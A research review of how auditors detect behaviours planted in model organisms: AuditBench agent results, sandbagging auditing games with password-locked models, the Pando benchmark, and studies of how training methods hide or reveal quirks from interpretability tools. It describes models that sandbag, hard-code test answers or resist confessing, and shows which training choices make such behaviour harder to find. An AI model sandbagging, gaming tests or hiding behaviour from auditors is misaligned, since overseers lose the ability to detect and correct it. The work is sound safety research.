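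The investigator is an agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model it is auditing and set that model's system prompt, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses, and another model judges whether any of them describes the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on every model in each set-up, so each set-up's overall success rate comes from 896 runs.

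Three of the black-box tools change how the agent samples from the model. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues. The other two come from the earlier audit. One has the model write the user's messages, and the other has it continue plain text. Each of the three also has an assisted version, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at once and the agent receives all the results.

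The five white-box tools are:

- steering towards honesty
- steering along a direction taken from prefills that tend to draw out confessions
- a list of active sparse-autoencoder latents
- the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into predictions of the next token
- activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate, all models |
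|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Text continuation, assisted | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, assisted | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, assisted | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, unassisted | Black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Records of automated test conversations | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

These figures come from a rerun of the experiments. Sheshadri and colleagues retrained some of the models after finding that those models had learned from faulty training data to write the user's next message.

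The five white-box tools helped with only one of the four kinds of model. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and then had the milder training against confessing. They made little difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same milder training. On models that had the stronger training against confessing, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points, so the gains and losses roughly cancel over the whole benchmark.

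A tool can make the agent less successful by distracting it. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to misalignment they did not have, and the agent then pursued false leads. In other cases, the agent failed to use the evidence a tool gave it. One model writes programs that contain the expected test results instead of solving the problem. When the agent audited this model, the autoencoder returned latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between what a tool reveals and what the agent concludes, and they think it may narrow as agents improve.

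The comparison also favours the black-box tools because the assisted ones can run up to 100 new prompts per call, on topics the agent can suggest. The white-box tools for latents, the logit lens and activation oracles always return readings from the same 50 general prompts, so the agent cannot inspect activations on prompts it chooses. This may be why no white-box tool helped to find the model that praises Anthropic's researchers, since general prompts would be unlikely to elicit the praise. When the agent used the assisted tool for writing user messages, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

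Some of the methods counted as black-box here also need more access than many outsiders have. The most successful tool, text continuation, requires control over the raw text that enters the model. The ordinary chat set-up, which resembles what most commercial APIs provide, succeeded 35.5% of the time.

### Telling sandbagging from weakness

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and the agent is not penalised if nine of its ten guesses are wrong. Real auditors also have to recognise a harmless model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute with FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested this. A red team prepared five models, some of which deliberately did badly on ability tests (sandbagging), and a blue team had to work out which ones.

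The two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The red team trained Cedar to imitate the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct unless a password appeared before the system prompt. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises, and its password was a two-space indentation in the tool descriptions instead of the usual four. Because the passwords restored the lost performance, the red team could prove that the models had kept the ability and were not using it.

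The other three models were harmless, but the red team had made two of them behave oddly and padded the third with layers that do nothing, to make it look larger. The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use deception probes, then another 80 in which it could also train the models. To win, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to both sandbagging models and at most 50% to each harmless one.

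| Model | What it was | Blue team's estimate before training access | Estimate after training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless; overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless; sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless; a small model with added layers | 95% | 95% |

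In the first phase, the blue team was right only about Oak. Even then, it was more suspicious of Oak's results on a set of reasoning tests, where Oak was not sandbagging, than of its results on the hacking exercises. The team described Cedar as the only model fit for deployment.

The team based these estimates mostly on prompting. They tried many system prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for unexpected improvements in test scores. But harmless models often improved as much as sandbagging ones, and different models responded to different prompts. Cedar improved less than the small Llama model that the team knew to be harmless. Reading Cedar's transcripts did not help either, because its mistakes looked like the ordinary mistakes of a weaker model.

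The probes, which the team built much as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had, would have led to better estimates. Cedar's deception scores were clearly raised on many of the tests, and more consistently than any other model's. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that the scores fell when they supplied the password. The difference remained after they controlled for whether the answers were correct, so the probe had picked up more than wrong answers.

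The blue team did not trust this signal enough to act on it. It had checked the probes on models told to sandbag, but could not be sure that the probes measured the same thing in a model trained to sandbag. Double negatives also set off the deception probes in both Baobab and Oak, as the red team had guessed they would. Maple's scores looked high as well, because the blue team had compared them with too small a sample of ordinary chat. The probe for Oak did not respond to sandbagging at all, but the blue team discovered this beforehand and ignored that probe.

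The rules allowed the red team to train its models against the kinds of black-box test it expected, but not against white-box detectors. An attacker without that restriction might have hidden Cedar from the probes too.

Training the models was the best way to find the sandbagging. The blue team fine-tuned each model on one correct solution from a test and measured how much its score rose, though it had no time to do this for Yew. Cedar improved greatly on test after test, which raised the team's estimate that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. Oak would have improved by about 35 points on the hacking exercises, but the team ran out of time to try them. The method also produced false alarms, since Baobab, which was harmless, gained ten points on a set of difficult science questions. An outsider could use this method on a closed model through a fine-tuning API.

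Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders only after they knew which models were sandbagging. Some latents active in Cedar and Oak looked suspicious, including one for an assistant admitting that its information might be wrong. But in the ordinary Llama model, the most active latent on the tests was one for refusing an unethical request, although the model had refused nothing. A blind auditor could easily have mistaken this for evidence of sandbagging. The researchers still disagree about whether the autoencoders would have helped.

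One blue team and ten models over two games are too few to give reliable error rates, but the results show how much the outcome depends on the models. In an earlier trial game with simpler models, black-box methods caught one of two sandbagging models and raised no false alarms. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an automated agent identified three saboteurs without flagging two harmless models, but those saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

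### Pando: the same ten examples for everyone

A white-box tool can appear useful when better prompting would have produced the same answer. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder. They object that AuditBench doesn't limit the number of black-box queries or control what a model will reveal about itself, whereas their own benchmark does both.

Each Pando model makes yes-or-no decisions about cars, films or possible policy violations. It receives ten facts, such as a car's colour, price and condition, and applies a hidden rule that depends on one to four of them. A rule based on two facts might accept new cars under $40,000 and used cars under $15,000. For each randomly chosen rule, Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B-instruct on 100,000 examples using rank-8 adapters. They kept only models that followed their rule at least 95% of the time.

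They also controlled how the models explained their decisions. Some learned to give the true reason after each decision. Others learned to give a false reason, based on facts that play no part in the rule, so the model above might say it accepted a car because it was black and had a powerful engine. The rest learned only to answer yes or no. There were 20 models for each combination of four rule sizes, three ways of answering and three subjects, or 720 in total.

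Every investigator sees the same ten randomly chosen questions with the model's answers, and may also see the output of one tool applied to those questions. GPT-5.1 turns this material into a natural-language rule, which GPT-4.1 uses to predict the model's decisions on 90 other questions. Since only the tool's output differs between investigators, a difference in accuracy should come from it.

The black-box competitor is prefilling. It starts the model's reply with its own decision and the word "because", then records how the model continues. Of the white-box tools, the simplest is the gradient. Let Δ be the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no", and *e*ₜ the vector that represents token *t* of the question. The importance of the token is

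*s*ₜ = ‖∂Δ/∂*e*ₜ‖

which measures how strongly the decision would respond to a small change in that token. Adding up the scores of the tokens that state a fact gives the importance of the fact. Relevance patching is a refinement that modifies how the calculation runs backwards through the network.

| Added to the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
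| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation (prefilling) | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse-autoencoder latents chosen by gradient | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking for the explanation gave the highest accuracy, though its lead over relevance patching is within the margin of error. When the explanations were false, asking for them gave slightly lower accuracy than having no explanation. The two gradient methods improved on the examples alone by about 3 to 6 points in every column. The other white-box tools made almost no difference, including circuit tracing, which maps how parts of the network influence one another.

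Accuracy understates what the gradient methods found, because an investigator may identify the right facts and still get a price threshold wrong. Zhong and colleagues therefore also scored which facts each proposed rule mentioned. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of mentioned facts that were correct (*P*) with the share of relevant facts that were mentioned (*R*):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

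For models without explanations, relevance patching raised this score from 61.6% to 78.4%. The gain was largest for the most complex rules, where every method predicted decisions with close to 60% accuracy.

### Why most of the internal tools failed

To find out what the tools were measuring, Zhong and colleagues looked at the importance scores for five of the facts in 80 car-buying models. They calculated how much of the variation in the scores depended on which fact was being scored, and how much additional variation depended on whether that fact belonged to the model's rule.

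| Method | Variation explained by which fact it is | Further variation explained by whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 5.3% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 2.3% |
| Most active autoencoder latents | 10.2% | 2.1% |
| Autoencoder latents chosen by gradient | 0.5% | 0.1% |

A model that reads a car's price has to represent the price whether or not the price affects its decision, so a tool that lists the concepts present in the activations will report it in both cases. The gradient measures how the decision responds to the price, which is close to what the investigator wants to know. For a similar reason, Dupre la Tour and Mossing ranked GPT-4o's latents by their estimated effect on an answer rather than by the change in their activation.

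Using the gradient to choose autoencoder latents did not help in Pando. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the latents do not divide up the gradient well. Gemma's public autoencoders also have no latent for "price matters to this decision", and a small adapter is unlikely to create a concept that the autoencoders already recognise.

Better use of the existing tools may not change much. Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent spend about 25 hours improving the investigator. The agent tried 78 versions, and the best was only 1 to 2 points more accurate than relevance patching and used no new kind of signal.

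Pando's models are small, their rules are artificial, and every relevant fact appears by name in the question. Real misbehaviour may depend on something that no single word expresses, and a score for each word would then be less useful. Investigators also cannot choose their ten questions, so they cannot follow up a suspicious answer as a real auditor would.

### New information or a shorter route

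Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much any tool can add. Let *D* be the examples, *V* the model's explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new question and *Y* the model's answer to it. The best possible accuracy with the tool exceeds the best possible accuracy without it by at most

√(½ · *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

The quantity *I* measures how much information *W* adds about *Y* for someone who already has *D*, *V* and *X*. If *W* adds nothing, the gain is zero. If *I* is 0.02 nats, the gain is at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points.

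This limit applies to a perfect reasoner. Real investigators miss things, so a tool can help them without adding any new information. One of Pando's comparison methods, a simple program, shows how large this effect can be. It finds decision trees consistent with the ten examples and takes the majority answer, without using the model's internals or explanations. On the models with false explanations, it was 78.5% accurate, almost the same as relevance patching at 78.7%. The program had the advantage of being given the form of the rule. Even so, much of the gain from relevance patching in that set-up could have come from reasoning better about the same ten examples. In the set-up without explanations, relevance patching was 2.6 points more accurate than the program, and it was better at identifying the relevant facts in all three set-ups.

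One model in AuditBench is sceptical of laws to regulate AI, and the agent discovered this in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting with it. The agent succeeded in 8 runs when given a list of autoencoder latents, some of which related to AI governance and regulation, and in 14 with activation oracles. Assisted prefilling and assisted text continuation each reached 15 without access to activations. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reported similar results for models trained to keep a secret. In most settings, an auditor did better with the logit lens and autoencoders than with inputs and outputs alone, but prefilling was more effective when the auditor asked about the secret directly. Training had also made the internals of one of the models unrealistically easy to interpret.

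Internals give an auditor new information when a good and a bad model would produce the same outputs. Cedar's wrong answers looked like those of a weaker model, but its activations differed. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe distinguished a lie from a true denial in the same words, and latent #10 became more active in GPT-4o while the misalignment score was still zero. The tool must still measure something connected to the behaviour, and the auditor needs enough evidence of its reliability to act on the result; the blue team had the right reading for Cedar but set it aside.

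The number of prompts an auditor can run also matters. In Pando, when explanations were absent or false, investigators given three examples instead of ten scored about 10 points higher with relevance patching than with the examples alone. This lead shrank as they received more examples. For behaviour that appears in ordinary answers, access to the weights may therefore mainly reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. Extra queries are much less useful against a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

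## Controlled tests of how training method changes what can be read

When a tool finds the planted behaviour in a model organism, the tool may be good, or the training may have left an unusually obvious mark. Researchers usually make these models by fine-tuning a finished assistant on examples that all concern one thing, whereas a model that picked up a bad habit during ordinary development would have learned it from a small part of a large and varied dataset. Three recent studies vary the training method and measure how well the same tools then work. The differences are large. A tool can easily find a habit in one model and miss it in another that shows it equally often.

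### A trace on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for signs of fine-tuning in text that had nothing to do with it. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same 10,000 web texts and compared their activations at a middle layer. For each of the first five token positions *j*, they computed the average difference:

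*δⱼ* = mean (*hⱼ*(fine-tuned) − *hⱼ*(original))

The average difference usually revealed the subject of the training, such as cakes or shares, even though it was measured on only the first few tokens of random web pages, which gave the model no cue about that subject. The researchers read the difference mainly in two ways. With Patchscope, they inserted it into a prompt that sets up a pattern of repeated words and recorded which words the model predicted next. They also steered the fine-tuned model with it while the model answered everyday requests. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, Patchscope gave words such as "stocks" and "investments". When the researchers steered this model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it promoted high-growth stocks instead.

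The study covered 33 model organisms. Twenty were trained to treat false facts as true, six were trained on Turner and colleagues' datasets and became emergently misaligned, six were trained to keep a word secret in a guessing game, and one was trained to express a love of cats. An agent running on GPT-5 tried to identify the purpose of each model's training, and a second model graded its answer from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 meant roughly that the agent had identified the broad subject.

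| What the agent received | Prompts it could send to both models | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings of the activation difference | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Readings of the activation difference | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

This is a much larger advantage for white-box access than AuditBench found, and the tool also worked on emergently misaligned models. But for those models, an agent could earn a grade of 2 by naming the subject, such as medicine, without noticing anything wrong with the advice. The agent reliably detected bad training data or odd behaviour from the readings alone in three of the six. It seems easier to tell from the trace what the training was about than whether it made the model malicious.

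Broad training leaves much less to read. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace when they applied the method to ordinary chat training. They also compared some of the false-fact models with the base model, which had no assistant training, so that the difference included both the chat training and the false facts. The agent still identified the false facts about as well as before, so the short, narrow training at the end had left a stronger trace than the much broader training before it.

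### Why the trace forms

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can reduce its loss by representing baking all the time, whatever it is reading. To test this, they took the unit vector *u* along the difference and gave the fine-tuned model the original model's value in that direction:

*h* → *h* − (*h*·*u*) *u* + (*h*ₒᵣᵢ𝓰ᵢₙₐₗ·*u*) *u*

If the trace is a form of overfitting, this replacement should make the model worse at predicting its training data and better at predicting other text. Both effects appeared in a Qwen model and a Llama model. In a Gemma model, predictions of the training data got clearly worse, but predictions of other text did not improve. The researchers think fine-tuning had changed Gemma's activations so much that replacing almost any part of them did some damage.

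A more varied training set should therefore leave a weaker trace. The researchers kept 40,000 documents about a false fact and added up to 80,000 unrelated ones. Adding a tenth as much unrelated text weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts the agent's average grade no longer rose above 2 in any setting. However, the models also learned the false facts less well, most noticeably the Llama model, whose trace disappeared soonest, so the trace may have weakened partly for that reason. Separating the effect of variety from the effect of weaker learning would require training models in different ways until they showed the same behaviour equally often.

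### The Model Organism Lottery

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, did this with three harmless habits, which they call quirks. One model treats eight false claims about baking cakes as true, such as that the oven should be at 450°F. Another favours Italian dishes when the conversation turns to food. A third brings up submarines whenever it discusses military matters.

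Each quirk was taught in seven ways. Several use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

| Training method | What the model learns from | Unrelated data |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | The normal preference training for an assistant, with the quirk in less than 2.5% of the pairs | Part of the method |
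| DPO after normal training | Pairs of answers that differ in whether they show the quirk | One version with, one without |
| Transcripts | Conversations in which the assistant shows the quirk | One version with, one without |
| Synthetic documents | News articles, advertisements and other texts that express the quirk indirectly | One version with, one without |

Integrated DPO comes closest to how a model might pick up a habit by accident. For this method, Szablewski and colleagues repeated Olmo's preference training with a few altered pairs, which they could do because Olmo's developers publish their training data. They also used Gemma 3, but had to add a preference stage to the finished model, so the Gemma version is less realistic. Both models have about one billion parameters, and all the training updated the full weights rather than a small adapter.

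Training each of three quirks with each of seven methods on two base models produced 42 models. Another 14 were trained on the cake data in a different order, and five were trained on newly generated data for the submarine quirk, for a total of 61.

The researchers also trained 96 "students" by distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers. Each student started as a clean model from a different family than its teacher, so a Gemma learned from an Olmo and vice versa. This prevented a quirk from passing through hidden signals that only models with the same starting weights seem to share. There were eight teachers for each quirk and family. Seven had been trained to show the quirk, and one was only instructed to. Each teacher taught two students, one with extra unrelated answers and one without.

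### Matching the behaviour

A quirk should be easier to read from a model that mentions submarines in every answer than from one that rarely does. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until all versions of a quirk appeared about equally often on relevant prompts. On 435 new prompts, nearly every version showed its quirk at a rate within six percentage points of the integrated version's. The exceptions were the Olmo models that had learned the cake facts from documents, which showed the quirk about 24% of the time, compared with 31% for the integrated version.

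The quirks differed much more. Olmo showed the Italian-food quirk in about 12% of relevant answers and the submarine quirk in about 77%. The unmodified Olmo already mentioned submarines in 21% of answers about military topics, so part of that behaviour predated the training. On unrelated prompts, the trained models in the main comparison showed their quirks at most 1% of the time.

As a black-box check, another language model read each tested model's ordinary answers to unrelated prompts and guessed what was unusual about that model. Its guesses were nearly useless for most versions. It did moderately well on the Olmo models that had learned about submarines from documents, so the researchers left these out of the main results, along with the matching Gemma models and all their students.

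The check shows that the quirks did not leak into unrelated answers. The guesser could not ask questions, so the check does not measure how hard the quirks were to find that way. An auditor who happened to ask about naval strategy would probably have noticed the submarines quickly.

### Four ways of reading the models

Szablewski and colleagues used four methods on the difference in activations between each model and the common ancestor of its family:

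- An activation oracle describes activations in words. The researchers fed it differences from 20 unrelated prompts and asked general questions about what they contained.
- Activation steering adds the difference while the model writes, much as in the earlier study.
- The logit lens treats the difference as if it were the output of the last layer and converts it into token probabilities.
- The Jacobian lens does the same after correcting for how representations change from layer to layer, which helps in the early layers.

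For a vector *v*, the logit lens computes

token probabilities = softmax(*U* · norm(*v*))

Here norm is the model's final rescaling step, *U* is the matrix that normally turns the last activation into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

With the activation oracle and steering, an investigator model had to name the quirk without being told what it was. With the two lenses, a judge was told the quirk and picked out the relevant tokens from the top 100, and the score was the total probability of those tokens. A lens can therefore score well by producing a few relevant words, such as words about the sea, that would mean little to an auditor who didn't already know the quirk.

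### Results by training method

The submarine quirk in Olmo is the clearest example, because the models showed it at similar rates and it was readable with the logit lens. The last two columns give the average total probability of relevant tokens at Olmo's final two layers.

| Training method | Answers that mention submarines | Logit lens, next-to-last layer | Logit lens, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
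| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| DPO with unrelated data | 77.5% | 7.3% | 9.5% |
| DPO alone | 74.9% | 10.1% | 20.8% |
| Transcripts with unrelated data | 76.6% | 0.8% | 16.2% |
| Transcripts alone | 75.2% | 0.3% | 68.7% |

At the last layer, the model trained on transcripts alone scores about 20 times as high as the integrated DPO model, although the integrated model mentions submarines slightly more often. One layer earlier, the transcript model has the lowest score of the five. A researcher who tested only one training method at one layer could therefore have reached very different conclusions about the logit lens, depending on which method and layer they chose.

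No training method consistently produced the most readable models. The ranking changed with the quirk, the reading method and sometimes the base model. But models trained with integrated DPO were usually among the hardest to read. With activation oracles and steering, they had the lowest or second-lowest score for every quirk in both model families. The logit lens gave one exception, the Italian food quirk, but the highest score there came from an early layer where Szablewski and colleagues consider the readings for that quirk no better than noise.

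Distilled models were also hard to read. The table gives the average share of verdicts in which the investigator correctly named the quirk from the activation oracle's descriptions.

| Models | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO models | 10.8% |
| All students of trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of transcript-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
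| Students of teachers trained with DPO after normal training | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated DPO teachers | 4.8% |

The last two figures are close to what chance agreement can produce, since the judges sometimes credited up to 6.4% of the guesses about a model with a different quirk. The students were hard to read even though they were trained on transcripts, like the most readable submarine model, so the content of the transcripts must matter as well as the training objective. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the unnatural style of the original training examples leaves a detectable trace in the model, while a student is trained on the quirk only as it appears in its teacher's normal writing. It may also matter that the researchers did not remove answers without the quirk. A student of an Italian-food teacher was trained mostly on ordinary answers about food, so its training examples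 had less in common.

Distillation did not hide every quirk. The quirk was fairly readable in students whose teachers had only followed an instruction, but those teachers and some of their students also showed it on unrelated prompts, which makes the result hard to interpret.

### Unrelated data, new data and a missing original

Once the researchers had matched the behaviour across models, adding an equal amount of unrelated data no longer reliably hid it. In eight comparisons of Olmo models using activation oracles, the added data substantially lowered accuracy in two, substantially raised it in two and made little difference in four. Logit lens results showed a moderate tendency towards lower readability in the mixed models.

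This differs from what Minder and colleagues found, perhaps partly because of the matching. A mixed model may need more training on the quirk itself to make up for the dilution. With DPO, for instance, Olmo was trained on 13,504 examples to learn the cake facts from mixed data, but only 2,688 without mixing. Half of the mixed examples concerned cakes, which is still two and a half times as many as without mixing. The two studies also used different reading methods and different unrelated data, so matching may not explain the whole disagreement.

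When the researchers taught the submarine quirk from entirely synthetic pairs instead of adapting existing ones, the models showed the quirk at similar rates but were generally harder to read. The order of the training examples made little difference, although the researchers tested this only on the cake facts, which were already hard to read.

Almost all the strong results required the original model for comparison. In the most readable submarine model, the logit lens gave relevant tokens a total probability of 68.7% when applied to the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations, but about 0.001% when applied to the fine-tuned model's activations alone. Someone who downloads a model without knowing its ancestor could only use the second method. Replacing the common ancestor with a sibling, which had gone through similar training without the quirk, also often changed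 the logit-lens results considerably.

### Judging a model organism by more than its behaviour

Narrow training can also damage a model, which may make it a poor test for any tool. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) therefore proposes three requirements. The model should show the planted behaviour when the trigger is present and not otherwise. It should keep its general knowledge and its ability to hold a conversation. Its reasoning and activations should look natural, meaning close to the original model's.

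They measure the naturalness of the reasoning by asking a judge to tell whether a worked solution to a mathematics problem came from the original or the modified model. If the judge does no better than guessing, the reasoning counts as natural. For activations, they turn the earlier study's trace into a score. They average the activation difference over 10,000 web passages at the first five tokens, use Patchscope to get 20 candidate tokens at each position, and have a judge mark those related to the planted behaviour:

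detectability = relevant tokens / all candidate tokens

If 20 of the 100 tokens are relevant, detectability is 20%. A perfectly natural model would score zero. This definition is narrow, because Patchscope could show nothing unusual in the activations at the start of a web page while activations elsewhere still carry an obvious mark.

To balance the requirements, Wang, Bau and Wallace treat training as a constrained problem, in which the planted behaviour should be as strong as possible while every other score stays above a chosen minimum. In practice, they first train the behaviour in and then blend the result with the original model:

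*W* = (1 − *q*) *W*ₒᵣᵢ𝓰ᵢₙₐₗ + *q* *W*ₜᵣₐᵢₙₑ𝒹

At *q* = 1 the trained model is unchanged, and at *q* = 0 the behaviour is gone. Blending a LoRA adapter only requires multiplying its scale *α* by *q*, so *q* = 0.5 halves the adapter's contribution. The original model is used as the other end of the blend because it meets all the minimum scores by definition, so there is no need to train a separate model for each requirement.

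### Damage can hide a behaviour too

Wang, Bau and Wallace tested 80 of the small decision-making models from Pando, all of which had learned to answer only yes or no. These models kept 85.7% of the original model's score for conversation and 46.7% of its score for natural reasoning. Retraining them on the same rules with DPO recovered much of the loss. In one example, a released model gave no reason when asked to explain its decision, while the retrained version could give one. Prefilling may therefore have worked poorly on such models partly because they had lost some of these abilities.

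The logit lens tended to improve most on the models that recovered the most knowledge and conversational ability. Across 19 of the Lottery's Olmo models, it also worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76), conversational quality (0.61) and natural reasoning (0.58).

An unrealistic model can therefore be easier or harder to read than a realistic one. Narrow training can leave an obvious trace, which makes a tool look better than it is, or damage the model, which makes the tool look worse than it is. But the correlations do not prove that damage was the cause. The Lottery's quirks differed in how readable they were and in how much training they needed, and with only 19 models, either difference could produce part of the pattern.

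Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behaviour. More recently, Wang, Bau and Wallace advised against adding chat data without checking the effect. Some of the evidence for this advice comes from Lottery models that lost conversational quality and natural reasoning after training on transcripts mixed with chat data. But Szablewski and colleagues discovered after their experiments that about 36% of the chat dataset they had mixed in was duplicates, which may have caused some of the damage.

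The new study also trained models with a more serious fault, bias in medical reasoning. One tends to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, another to choose aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third to choose low doses for Asian patients. To check that each model responds to the relevant patient characteristic, the researchers use pairs of questions that differ only in whether the patient has it. DPO kept these models closer to the original than supervised fine-tuning did, and blending preserved more of their abilities and naturalness. An AI agent's success in auditing them again varied with the validation scores.

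Keeping the altered model close to the original sensibly guards against accidental damage, but closeness is only a proxy for realism. A model that became biased over months of ordinary training might differ in many ways from the model it started from, and nobody has such a model, with a known cause for its bias, to compare with the artificial ones.

### Emergent misalignment and backdoors

These studies cast doubt on how easily an auditor could detect misbehaviour that nobody planted. They bear less directly on the misalignment directions and defection probes, partly because of how researchers compute them. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector *δ* to every activation. The addition cancels in a misalignment direction, which subtracts one average from another:

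(*μ*ₘᵢₛ + *δ*) − (*μ*ₐₗ + *δ*) = *μ*ₘᵢₛ − *μ*ₐₗ

Adding the same vector *δ* to every activation would shift every score of a probe with direction *d* by the same amount, *δ*·*d*. That could make a fixed threshold wrong, but it would leave the order of the prompts, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. So a constant trace of the training subject cannot explain the success of Anthropic's defection probes. Real traces are not perfectly constant, however, and backdoor training may leave an artefact of its own.

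Methods that compare a fine-tuned model with its original are more affected by *δ*, because the difference between the two models contains all of it. OpenAI's first ranking of GPT-4o's latents used such a comparison, although OpenAI also tested the latents by steering. Vetter and colleagues avoided most of the problem by comparing two fine-tuned copies with each other, and Nadaf did so by removing a component common to all the models.

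This doubt is a bigger problem for the early warning from GPT-4o's toxic persona latent. The best evidence for that warning came from models trained on 6,000 examples of a single kind, and such narrow training leaves strong traces. The latent's activation might rise much less if the same bad examples were a small part of a broad training run, as in integrated DPO. The Lottery cannot settle this, because its models have about a billion parameters and habits far simpler than a malicious character.

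The Lottery also tests backdoor detection under harder conditions than a defection probe does. Its quirks appear in response to a subject, but the main tests used prompts unrelated to that subject, whereas a defection probe reads the model when the trigger is already in the prompt. In a side experiment with sparse autoencoders on Gemma, only one of 12 models had more quirk-related latents than the noise level on general prompts, but all five submarine models did on prompts about military matters. The Italian food quirk remained hard to detect even on prompts about food, so a relevant prompt helps but is not always enough.

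### Whether a causal result needs a realistic model

An experiment on cause and effect arguably does not need a typical model. Soligo and colleagues nearly eliminated a misaligned Qwen's bad answers by removing a direction, which showed that the direction mattered in that Qwen, however artificial its training. The Lottery does not contradict this, because it tested whether an auditor could discover a habit, not whether a known direction controls one. A direction can have a strong effect and still be hard to find.

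The reply works for claims about the model in the experiment, provided that the intervention removes what the researchers think it removes. Minder and colleagues showed that replacing the activations along a training trace makes a model worse at its training task. An ablation might therefore reduce misalignment by undoing some of the fine-tuning in general. Ablating random directions controls for accidental damage but does not rule this out, because random directions are unlikely to contain the trace. A better control is to check whether the model still does what it was trained to do, such as give bad medical advice, after it stops misbehaving elsewhere. When Nadaf removed directions during training, neither the misalignment nor the narrow behaviour appeared.

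The reply does not support using the same direction to monitor or repair models that came to misbehave in another way. Distillation offers a practical way to test that. Researchers could have a misaligned model answer ordinary questions, train a clean model from another family on the answers, and match the two models' misalignment rates. They could then compute a new direction in the student and repeat the ablation. If the ablation worked as well as in the teacher, the result would not depend on the style of the original training examples. If it failed despite the matched misalignment rates, single-direction control would look more like a product of the training method.
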